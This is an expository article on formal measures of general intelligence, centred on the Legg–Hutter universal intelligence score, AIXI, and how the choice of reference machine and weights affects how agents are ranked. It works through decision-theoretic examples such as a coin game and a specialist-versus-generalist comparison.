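# Formal measures of general intelligence and how to compare agents across environments

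## Agents, environments and what a score is for

A formal measure of general intelligence scores agents, or at least ranks them, by how well they do across many different environments. An agent may be a computer program, an animal or a person. Researchers in artificial intelligence wanted such measures because the familiar tests suit only humans. An IQ ranks a person against other people, which means little for a machine whose abilities may lie far outside the human range. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known proposal in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, took from them the common idea of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula that averages the agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Much of the later work changes some part of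 that formula.

### Agents, histories and value

The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Legg and Hutter explain it with a guessing game. Before two tossed coins settle, the player guesses whether none, one or both will come up heads. The player wins the coins if the guess is right and otherwise nothing, and the game continues with two new coins.

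The player is the agent. The coins, the tossing and the paying out make up the environment. In each round the agent takes an action (the guess), and the environment returns an observation (the number of heads) and a reward (1 for a right guess, 0 for a wrong one). The history is the record of all observations, rewards and actions up to a given moment. An agent, or policy, is a rule that maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities for the next action. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history. With two fair coins, guessing one head wins with probability 1/2, and guessing zero or two heads each wins with probability 1/4. These definitions don't depend on how the agent works inside, so the rule "always guess one" and a person pressing buttons on a keyboard are both agents.

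The rules for when the environment gives rewards define the agent's goal. Legg and Hutter chose this approach because one cannot explain a task to a dog, or to an arbitrary program, but one can reward it for doing the right thing. Chess and the coin game therefore differ only in their rules for producing observations and rewards.

The value of an agent in an environment is its expected total reward there. If the coin game runs for a hundred rounds and gives a reward of 0.01 for each correct guess, the total cannot exceed 1. With fair coins, "always guess one" has a value of 0.50 and "always guess two" a value of 0.25. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads four times in five, the probability of exactly one head is 0.32 and that of two heads is 0.64. The two values become 0.32 and 0.64, which reverses the agents' ranking. A better agent than either would count the heads and change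 its guess to two if the coins seemed to land heads more than two times in three, because two heads are then more likely than exactly one.

Which agent has the higher total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. One agent might earn 0.9 per round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round for good. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. The usual remedy is a discount, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. A factor of 0.95, for example, gives an agent a horizon of about 20 steps. Legg and Hutter object that for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. They instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so value always lies between 0 and 1.

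### Priors, complexity and the reference machine

An agent rarely knows which environment it is in, and neither does the person who built it. A prior is the probability someone gives each possible environment before seeing any evidence. People often rely on priors without noticing. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference for the simpler rule, Occam's razor, as a part of intelligence and build it into their weights, which requires a measure of simplicity.

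They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. A string that records a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. An environment's complexity is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment that produces an endlessly intricate stream of observations is complex, but it is still easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

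The length of a program depends on the language, so the theory measures all lengths on one reference machine, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). On a machine with a built-in instruction for "toss two coins and compare with the guess", the program for the coin game takes only a few bits, while another machine needs a longer one. The difference is limited because one machine can run another's programs if an interpreter is put in front of them. The extra length is therefore at most the length of the interpreter, and this limit is the same for every object.

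Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the prior, so a 13-bit environment gets one eighth of the weight of a 10-bit environment. This weighting of all computable environments is the universal distribution. An agent's Legg–Hutter score is its average value under this distribution.

### A definition is not a test

Nobody can calculate a Legg–Hutter score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Legg and Hutter accept this because they offer a definition of intelligence rather than a test of it. A definition specifies the quantity that a test then estimates, with some error. They compare this to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity that would allow a shorter description. Nobody can check that in full, so in practice statisticians check for particular regularities. If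 passing those checks were the definition of randomness, someone could construct a sequence that had an obvious pattern but passed them all, and it would count as random.

A program with separate routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies might earn a respectable IQ in the same way, yet be next to useless at anything else. So there is good reason to define intelligence before measuring it. A definition can't be mistaken in the way a measurement can, so we need other criteria for judging it. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) borrows four from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A definition should stay close to the everyday concept, and be exact, scientifically fruitful and simple. Chen judges fruitfulness by whether researchers can carry out a test with reasonable resources and, most important for anyone who means to act on the result, whether an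 agent that does better in the test is also likely to do better in similar conditions outside it.

### The choice that a metric should serve

Not everyone who uses the score means to act on it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by both inventors of the Legg–Hutter score, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the score to argue that intelligence forms a continuum from human level up to a theoretical maximum. They call their use of it "not literal" and allow that one might restrict the average to tasks of human interest. A rough measure is enough for that kind of argument, but someone who must choose which of two agents to build or deploy, without knowing what environment it will meet, needs the score to rank those two correctly.

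The standard theory of such choices is expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so one should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If getting wet has a utility of 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and staying dry without it 8, the outcomes rank as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which choice the theory recommends.

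The best-known argument for multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the products is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility (2022). Suppose a person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons never run in a circle. Suppose too that any lottery ranked between two others is as good as some mixture of those two, and that mixing both options with the same third lottery never changes which one the person prefers. Then there is a utility function for which this person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

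Agents fit the scheme without much work. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), consider a designer who has a probability $p(E)$ for each environment $E$ in a set $\mathbf{E}$. If $V(f,E)$ is the value of agent $f$ in environment $E$, then the value of the agent to the designer is

$$V(f,\mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\,V(f,E).$$

Agents correspond to the options, environments to the weather, and value to utility. In the coin game, a designer who thinks the coins are fair with probability $q$, and bent otherwise, compares an expected value of $0.50q + 0.32(1-q)$ for "always guess one" with $0.25q + 0.64(1-q)$ for "always guess two". "Always guess one" has the higher expected value when $q$ is above about 0.56.

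This standard judges an agent by the results its designer could expect, not by how things turn out. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a story in which a stranger lays twenty banknotes on a table and asks of each in turn, "Yes or no?" Each "yes" earns the player the note until the thirteenth, when a "yes" gets the player shot. A player too dull to have noticed the pattern might say "no" and live, but nobody choosing a player in advance, without knowing about the gun, would choose that one.

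A second, abstract example will help compare metrics. Two agents, a specialist and a generalist, may face any of three environments, A, B and C. The specialist performs very well in A but poorly in B and C, while the generalist performs moderately well in all three.

| | Value in A | Value in B | Value in C | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
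| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The specialist wins clearly under the first set of weights and loses clearly under the second, although the agents are the same in both columns. The order changes where the weight on A passes 3/7, or about 0.43. If one agent had been at least as good as the other in every environment and better in at least one, it would have ranked first under any set of positive weights, and nobody would need a metric to choose it. Metrics are useful for pairs like this one, where each agent is better somewhere and the ranking depends on the weights.

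In expected utility theory, the weights are the chooser's own probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the Legg–Hutter score has exactly the form of an expected utility, with the universal distribution in place of those probabilities. They welcome the form but reject the weights, because they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They also note that decision theory has rules that use no weights. In the example, the generalist is the better choice if agents are compared by their worst-case scores (0.5 against 0.2), but the specialist is better if they are compared by their largest shortfall from the best available agent (0.3 against 0.4).

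*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) objects to the addition itself, because a weighted sum assumes that performances in different environments are comparable. A score of 0.5 at chess and a score of 0.5 at nursing may have no common unit. This is a serious objection to an abstract ranking of minds. It has less force when someone has to choose between the specialist and the generalist, because either choice already trades off A against B, and stating the weights at least lets others see how.

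The chooser also has to decide what the options are before adding anything up. The forum post *what makes a theory of intelligence useful* distinguishes choosing a single action, choosing a policy, and choosing which agent to build physically, where limits on computation start to matter. Often the option is not yet a finished agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) defines performance as expected return averaged over the designer's uncertainty about the environment, the reward, and the policy that the design work will produce, so this measure rates a design process. Genewein and colleagues argue similarly that AIXI, the uncomputable agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, learns from scratch, so its proper counterpart is a model architecture together with its training algorithm, rather than a model already trained.

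A harder complication is that the weights may depend on which agent is chosen. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers a person who must decide whether to hand over to an AI system before knowing which problems will come up. The system only needs to be better in expectation, even if it is worse on some problems. But a system that can do more also changes which problems its owner faces, so the expected performance of the person and the system must be calculated over different distributions of problems. Suppose A currently has probability 0.6, but rivals withdraw from A once the specialist is in place, reducing its probability to 0.2 and leaving B and C at 0.4 each. The specialist's expected score then falls from 0.62 to 0.34, which makes the generalist, at 0.50, the better choice. A metric that applies the same fixed weights to every agent cannot account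 for this change.

### Seven requirements

We can say fairly exactly what a metric must do to help with this choice. The first two requirements below follow from the decision itself. The other five address problems with the Legg–Hutter score that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy listed in a post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (2013); the names in brackets are Kosoy's.

1. The order of the agents agrees with the choice that the user would make from stated beliefs and goals. A user who gives A a probability of 0.6 should find the specialist on top, and a user who gives it 0.2 should find the generalist there.

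2. The order does not flip with arbitrary conventions. The reference machine, the unit of reward in one environment, and the decision to count two similar environments as one or as two carry no information about the agents. A change in any of them should leave the ranking alone.

3. The metric counts computation (efficiency). The Legg–Hutter score sets no limit on the time or memory an agent uses, which is how an uncomputable agent can come first. A real user has a particular machine and a clock, and a chess program that searches every game to the end will lose on time.

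4. The metric applies to embedded agents, which their environment computes and can read, change or destroy (duality). In the coin game only guesses, observations and rewards pass between player and table, so nothing that happens on the table can break the player. A robot enjoys no such protection.

5. Goals can concern the world and not only an input signal (ontology). An agent that maximises a signal does best by seizing control of the signal, and Legg and Hutter themselves concede that a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the environment, would be more accurate. Russell and Subramanian define utility on the history of world states from the start, and treat it as the designer's and not the agent's.

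6. Trivial agents do not score high through degenerate goals (degeneracy). Once goals may vary freely, one can find a goal for any object that it serves to perfection, as a stone serves the goal of lying still. A user who ranked agents by how well they serve some goal or other could end up buying the stone.

7. Someone with limited resources can estimate the metric (verifiability). The universal distribution includes environments whose programs run for any length of time, so the average cost of simulating them is beyond all bounds. An estimate that arrives after the agent is already at work comes too late for the choice.

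Kosoy supports the last of these with an argument from evolution: natural selection produced human intelligence with limited computation, so it must be possible to measure intelligence with limited computation. The argument proves less than it seems to, because selection depended on how organisms compared in the places where they lived, not on an average over all computable worlds. The user's deadline is a better reason for limiting the computation. In the same post, Kosoy credits Orseau and Ring with proposals on efficiency and duality, and offers a new metric that also deals with ontology but admits that it leaves degeneracy and verifiability unsolved.

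Legg and Hutter had drawn up their own list, which only partly overlaps with this one. They wanted a measure that was unbiased and practical, which is close to the second and seventh requirements, and they argued against including computational resources in the definition. Nothing on their list resembles the first requirement. They consider it a merit that their score doesn't depend on subjective criteria, but a user with good reasons to expect environment A may choose the wrong agent by relying on a score that ignores those reasons.

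## The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter built their formula by splitting the phrase "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into parts and finding a mathematical counterpart for each. When they presented it at conferences, some listeners objected that no equation could define intelligence, and others that the formula was already well known. Its parts are familiar from reinforcement learning and the theory of computation. It is harder to say how the formula ranks agents, and Legg and Hutter proved less about this than a quick reading suggests.

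### From the phrase to the formula

Agents learn their goals through the reward signal. Building a goal into each agent instead would tie it to a single task. But as psychologists know from work with animals, an agent that relies on rewards must discover what the task is before it can solve it, and a low total reward doesn't show which step failed.

The broadest "wide range of environments" would include every possible rule that assigns probabilities to observations and rewards. Most of these rules have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test, and they have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore keep only the environments whose probabilities a program can compute. These environments can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can compute that each side of a fair coin has probability 1/2, even though no program can predict the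 tosses. The restriction also excludes nothing that physicists are known to have found. Even quantum computers, which solve some problems faster, compute nothing that an ordinary computer couldn't compute given enough time.

The "ability to achieve" is the agent's value, its expected total reward, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1 in every environment. What remains is to combine infinitely many values into one number. A plain average is impossible, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments add up to infinity. The weights have to shrink along some list of the environments, and Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to order the list from simple to complex. If $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment $\mu$, $V_\mu^\pi$ the value of agent $\pi$ in it, and $E$ the set of computable environments with capped rewards, the score is

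$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

The sum would still be infinite if every string of bits counted as a program. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, each with weight $2^{-n}$, so each length would add 1 to the sum. The reference machine therefore accepts only a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another. The weights of these programs add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

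Keeping the sum finite is a reason for the weights to shrink, but it doesn't justify these particular weights. Other non-negative weights give a formula of the same form. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the whole family "weighted intelligence measures" and treats the Legg–Hutter score as the prototype.

### Why the weights follow complexity and not difficulty

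One might weight environments by their difficulty, since people associate intelligence with solving hard problems. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. By this definition, a complex environment that always gives full reward is easy, because an agent can get full reward by doing nothing.

Their reason for preferring complexity is that an agent in a new environment has to guess how the environment works, and the reward is only one part of that. They want the score to favour agents that guess the simplest explanation of what they have seen. The game with the twenty banknotes shows how the weights do this. After twelve rounds in which "yes" earned a note, two explanations fit equally well: "yes" always pays, or "yes" pays except in round 13, when it gets the player shot. The exception makes the second program longer. If it takes ten extra bits,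 the plain game has 1,024 times the weight of the game with the gun. Let each note be worth 1/20. Saying "yes" in round 13 gains 1/20 in the plain game and, in the other, forfeits the seven notes still to come, or 7/20. After weighting, the gain is about 146 times the loss, so the player who says "yes" gets the higher score despite dying in one of the games. (Rewards can't be negative, so the formula counts the player's death as nothing worse than seven lost notes.)

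Weighting by difficulty alone would also make the sum infinite again. Infinitely many environments have "always say yes" as their simplest perfect solution, because any amount of irrelevant detail can be added to the plain game without changing which actions earn reward. These environments are all equally difficult, so they would all get the same weight. Weighting by complexity gives them different weights, since adding more detail requires a longer program.

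Neither quantity depends on running time. Factoring a huge number counts as easy by this definition, because a short program that tries every divisor eventually solves it.

### A ladder of agents

Legg and Hutter test whether the formula matches intuition by applying it to a series of simple agents. The lowest-scoring of these acts at random. It fails to exploit even obvious regularities, but it still collects reward in environments that give reward regardless of what the agent does.

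Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very high value in chess and a low value almost everywhere else. If the rules of chess take 500 bits to write down, perfect play adds at most $2^{-500}$ to its score, far less than a tiny improvement in a ten-bit environment would add. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the general objection that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the environments below 100 bits determine the score almost completely. Any single complex environment certainly has little effect on the score, but it is less clear that all of them together do, because the number of environments grows nearly as fast as their individual weights shrink as complexity increases.

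A one-step learner keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best average for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter argue that this agent scores higher than both the random agent and Deep Blue because almost every environment has some structure it can use.

Two small environments show what the one-step learner lacks. In the first, the agent can only choose "up" or "down", and in round $k$ it earns $2^{-k}$ if its action differs from the one before. The first action earns nothing, so always alternating earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, while repeating one action earns 0. The one-step learner cannot connect an action with the previous one, so Legg and Hutter introduce an agent whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards. We have to assume that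 this table groups rewards of different sizes together, because the rewards halve every round and the agent would otherwise never meet the same case twice.

The second environment is a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, which earns $2^{-k-4}$ in round $k$, or climb, which earns nothing. From the top it slides down in the next round whatever it does and earns $2^{-k}$. An agent that always rests collects 1/32 + 1/64 + …, or 1/16 in total. One that climbs every other round collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. An agent that considers only the next reward always prefers resting to climbing, and a longer memory doesn't change that. Legg and Hutter therefore add a two-step planner, which maximises the sum of the next two rewards. At the start, resting twice would earn it 1/32 + 1/64, about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding would earn 0 + 1/4, so it climbs. This agent would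 fail on a taller slide that gave its reward only in the third round.

It is worth working out how the random agent does in the same two environments.

| Agent | Alternation | Slide |
|---|---|---|
| Same action every time ("up", "rest") | 0 | 0.06 |
| One-step learner | about 0.18 | about 0.08 |
| Random agent | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Best possible | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The learner's figure in the alternation environment is based on its giving untried actions a value of zero and breaking ties at random. After a switch of action earns a reward, the learner mostly repeats the new action when it should switch again. In the slide environment, the figure follows Legg and Hutter's assumption that the learner has settled on resting and climbs only by chance, one time in twenty. The random agent does better in both environments, which are very simple and so have the most weight in the score.

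This shows that the ranking depends on a balance between many short programs. Nobody has calculated that balance, so this doesn't prove that the random agent has the higher score overall. Legg and Hutter write that the better agent wins "in general" or in "almost all" environments, but the score is a weighted sum, and a majority of environments may carry very little of the weight. Their argument for the longer memory has a similar gap. The agent with more memory can adapt to every regularity that the one-step learner can, but it may take much longer. In the coin game, the one-step learner has nine averages to estimate, one for each pair of observation and guess. The agent with the longer memory has more than a hundred to estimate in a game that lasts only a hundred rounds.

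A theorem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the ranking of any two agents that behave differently depends on how the environments are weighted. There is some history after which the first agent is more likely than the second to take a certain action. The first therefore does better in an environment that reproduces this history and then gives full reward forever if the agent takes that action, and no reward forever if it doesn't. The same construction also gives an environment where the second does better. So, as with the specialist and the generalist, neither agent is at least as good as the other in every computable environment.

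Bruce Edmonds had raised a related objection, based on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all problems. Legg and Hutter reply, correctly, that their average isn't uniform, but this also means that the ranking depends entirely on the weights. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) later said that the sensible ordering of simple agents "can be shown", but for the agents on the ladder there is only a plausible case. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that comparisons between more complex agents are usually difficult to establish. They leave open where a human would rank, and suggest that some learning algorithms might rank higher. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting structural facts about the score.

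### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

One ranking does have a proof. It starts from an observation by Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, that the sum over all environments equals the agent's value in a single environment, $\xi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = V_\xi^\pi, \qquad \xi = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \mu .$$

One can treat $\xi$ as a single environment that picks an environment $\mu$ with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$ before the first round and then behaves like $\mu$. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder goes to an environment that always gives zero reward. An agent's expected reward in $\xi$ is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the separate environments, which is its score. The agent with the highest score is therefore the one with the highest expected reward in $\xi$.

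A player in the lottery doesn't know which environment it has drawn, but the history provides evidence. If $\mu(h)$ is the probability that environment $\mu$ gives to the observations and rewards in history $h$, given the actions taken, Bayes' rule changes the weights to

$$w(\mu \mid h) = \frac{2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(h)}{\sum_{\nu \in E} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h)} .$$

Suppose there are only two environments, the coin game with fair coins at 10 bits and the one with bent coins at 13 bits. Fair coins start with eight times the weight of bent ones, which gives them a probability of 0.89. The chance of two heads is 0.25 with fair coins and 0.64 with bent ones, so each round that gives two heads multiplies the odds on bent coins by 2.56. The probability of fair coins falls to 0.76 after one such round and to 0.55 after two in a row. Guessing "one" is better than guessing "two" only while that probability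 is above 0.56. If the first two rounds both give two heads, the ideal player therefore guesses "one" in those rounds and switches to "two" in the third.

The coins show the same faces whatever the player guesses. In most environments actions also affect what the agent will see and earn later, so it has to plan. Let $V^*(h)$ be the highest expected future reward after history $h$. It satisfies

$$V^*(h) = \max_a \sum_{o,r} \xi(o,r \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r + V^*(h,a,o,r)\,\bigr],$$

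where $\xi(o,r \mid h,a)$ is the probability of the next observation and reward under the updated weights. AIXI is the agent that always takes an action $a$ that achieves this maximum. No agent can have a higher expected reward in the lottery, so none can have a higher score. The equation also settles when to explore. AIXI tries something unfamiliar when what it may learn is worth more in later reward than the attempt costs, and not otherwise. No computer can run AIXI, because its weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity.

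The proof is short because the score was derived from AIXI, an agent Hutter had already devised. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses AIXI to define an "intelligence order relation", in which one agent ranks at least as high as another if it has at least as much expected reward in the lottery after every possible history. This demanding condition leaves many pairs of agents unranked. The score compares agents only from the start of the game, so it can rank every pair. AIXI comes first under either rule by construction. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states the belief that the order relation reliably ranks agents by intelligence, but offers no proof.

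Legg and Hutter also cite independent evidence that AIXI is a good agent, but some of it has since weakened. In 2006 they pointed out that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. The later theorem shows that the same is true of every agent, including the random one. Legg and Hutter also cite a proof that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum wherever this is possible for a general agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports a result by Laurent Orseau that qualifies this. An agent of AIXI's kind does not converge to the optimum in all computable environments, because it may stop exploring while its initial beliefs are still wrong. An agent that uses Thompson sampling does converge. It draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. AIXI still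 has the higher score because the score counts expected reward from the first round onwards, but someone who cares only about eventual performance would have reason to choose the Thompson sampling agent.

### What the score means to someone choosing an agent

The lottery also lets us read the score as an expected utility. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities without changing the order of the agents. The expected utility is that of a person who believes the world was drawn from the universal distribution and who values outcomes by the reward they produce.

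The ranking of the specialist and the generalist depends heavily on the beliefs behind the weights. Suppose that A, B and C are the only environments and that the program for A is one bit longer than those for B and C, which are equally long. The weights are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, under which the generalist ranked first. If the program for A is instead one bit shorter than the other two, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the specialist scores 0.55 to the generalist's 0.50. A two-bit change in the length of A's program relative to the others is therefore enough to reverse the ranking, and changing the reference machine can easily shift a program's length by more than that. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that on some reference machines even AIXI scores close to zero.

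Legg and Hutter's case for these beliefs begins with the agent, which has to favour some explanations over others before it can learn anything. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* derives a guarantee for a learner that predicts a sequence using the universal distribution. If a program of $K$ bits can produce the sequence, the squares of the probabilities that the learner gives to wrong answers in each round add up to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$. For a 100-bit program the limit is about 35, however long the sequence continues. So a learner that starts with the wrong expectations will correct them, provided that it keeps receiving evidence. A person who chooses an agent once, before deployment, has no chance to make such corrections, so the weights need to be right at the start.

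Dominitz and Manski, who reject these weights, also respond to the argument that Occam's razor has succeeded in machine learning. They cite the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who argues that the good reasons for preferring simple hypotheses in machine learning are about how to learn well from limited data and don't assume that the truth is simple.

Someone choosing an agent usually knows a good deal about the world already. The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests updating the universal distribution on data from our universe, which rules out programs inconsistent with what we have observed. One commenter replied that the agent is supposed to do this itself. A good learner eventually will, but it may earn little reward in the meantime. If the chooser has strong evidence for environment A, the specialist's 0.9 there is worth more than the generalist's 0.5, and the chooser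 can use that evidence without waiting for an agent to discover it. Updating keeps the universal distribution where evidence is lacking and makes the score more useful for an actual choice, but the score is then no longer a single scale for everyone.

The assumption about utility is just as strong. For every environment that rewards an agent for winning at chess, there is one with an only slightly longer program that rewards it for losing, so the score gives both nearly the same weight. This is reasonable for measuring how well an agent adapts to whatever it is asked to do. But a person who wants to win at chess has no use for the ability to lose, and would be better off with Deep Blue than with the one-step learner, even though the score ranks the learner higher.

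### The score in current use

Today the score is mainly used as a common scale for discussion. The most prominent example is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., June 2026), which places three kinds of system on the scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every area of human activity. AIXI is at the upper end of the scale.

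They use the continuum in the formula to discuss the route from AGI to ASI without fixing the exact point where either begins. They also use the formula to make a claim about breadth. On any particular set of benchmarks, a specialised system such as a large neural network may outperform AIXI, even if AIXI has received the same training data. But as the set of tasks grows towards all computable ones, AIXI must eventually come out ahead.

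Genewein and colleagues define the two lower positions by comparison with people and give no system a number. To count as ASI, a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. This standard is much easier to imagine than a value of $\Upsilon$, but nothing in the report connects the two. They note that real systems may be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in ours. They also consider it an open problem how any finite benchmark could measure general intelligence beyond the human level.

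Medicine, law and engineering would take very long programs to describe, so each has a negligible weight under the universal distribution, as chess does. A system could surpass every human institution at such work and gain almost nothing in Legg–Hutter score, unless the same abilities also helped it in very simple environments. They plausibly would, because a system with such broad skills has probably learned how to learn. But that is a conjecture about how such systems work, and the formula does not guarantee it.

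## How the reference machine decides the ranking

Changing the reference machine changes the lengths of programs, and a difference of two bits was enough to reverse the order of the specialist and the generalist. Even one bit can be enough. If the programs for A, B and C are equally long, the specialist scores 0.43 and the generalist 0.50, but the specialist leads once the program for A is one bit shorter. Anyone who uses the universal distribution has to choose a machine. A theorem from the 1960s limits the harm a poor choice can do when compressing and predicting data, but barely limits it when ranking agents that act.

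### The invariance theorem

The theorem puts into a formula the earlier point about interpreters. If $c$ is the length of the shortest interpreter that makes a universal machine $U$ behave exactly like another, $V$, then

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \quad \text{for every } x,$$

and exchanging the machines gives a limit in the other direction. Since the constant does not depend on $x$, it matters less as objects become more complex. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's own view of its size. He supposed that "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits and not by tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* practically unique.

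The theorem doesn't limit $c$ itself. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example with an ordinary universal machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, and a string $s$ of a million coin tosses. Given random input, $U_{\text{nice}}$ prints $s$ with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ if its input is 0, and otherwise drops the leading 1 and runs the rest on $U_{\text{nice}}$. This machine is also universal, but it prints $s$ with probability at least 1/2.

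Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for any two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as sequences get longer, but if the sequence is fixed first, one can pick two machines that make the gap as large as one likes. The Legg–Hutter score is closer to the second case because it gives the largest weights to environments with very short programs. A constant of a few hundred bits is small compared with the complexity of a long novel, but far larger than that of a 10-bit coin game.

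### Why predictors recover and agents may not

A predictor that relies on $U_{\text{bad}}$ starts by giving $s$ a probability of at least 1/2. If the real sequence is different, it will probably differ from $s$ within the first few bits, and Bayes' rule then rules out $s$ for good. The limit on a predictor's errors is proportional to the sequence's complexity, so a change of machine raises it only by a constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore consider the choice of machine largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

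The constant can still have a large effect. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on one machine's universal distribution and tested on another's. If complexities on the two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, an environment's share of the total weight grows by a factor of at most $4^c$, or 16,384 for 7 bits, and the training error's contribution to the guarantee can grow by the same factor. This factor does not depend on the sequence's length, and more accurate training can compensate for it.

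A predictor learns the right answer after every guess, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* examines how this affects AIXI. AIXI's expectations about the reward from its own behaviour converge to the truth, but its expectations about actions it never takes may stay wrong forever. If a false expectation keeps AIXI from trying an action, it will never see evidence against that expectation.

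The score also counts rewards from the first round, under the initial weights, so an agent that learns slowly cannot make up the loss. A kind of invariance theorem holds for the score, but it is very weak. If complexities on two reference machines differ by at most $c$ bits, each weight changes by at most a factor of $2^c$ in either direction, and so does each agent's score. One agent is therefore certain to stay ahead of another only if its score was more than $4^c$ times as high. For a single bit that factor is four, and the specialist and the generalist are never that far apart in the example. For 7 bits it is 16,384, which may be impossible for any pair of agents, because an environment that always gives full reward adds the same amount to every score. If its program has 14 bits or fewer, that amount is at least 1/16,384, and no score can exceed 1, so no score can be more than 16,384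 times another.

### A machine that makes every agent equal

Leike and Hutter construct machines to show how bad a choice of reference machine can be. They discount future rewards and scale the total so that a reward of 1 in every round has a value of 1. They weight each environment by the probability that random bits, read as a program, produce it. This probability equals the weight $2^{-K}$ up to a constant factor.

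Their "indifference prior" applies to an agent that cares about only a fixed number of rounds, $m$, and has two actions, 0 and 1. The bad machine $U'$ reads the first $m$ bits of its input as a mask $s$ and the rest as a program $p$ for an ordinary machine $U$. In every round where the mask has a 1, $U'$ flips the agent's action before passing it on:

$$U'(s\,p,\; a) = U(p,\; a \text{ xor } s).$$

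All masks have the same weight. With two rounds there are four masks, and whether the agent chooses 0 and 0 or 0 and 1, the program receives each of the four possible pairs of actions with probability 1/4. The rewards therefore no longer depend on what the agent does. In the alternation game of the previous section, for instance, every agent would earn about 0.25, the same as the random agent. Since all agents have the same score on this machine, the metric cannot be used to choose between them, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

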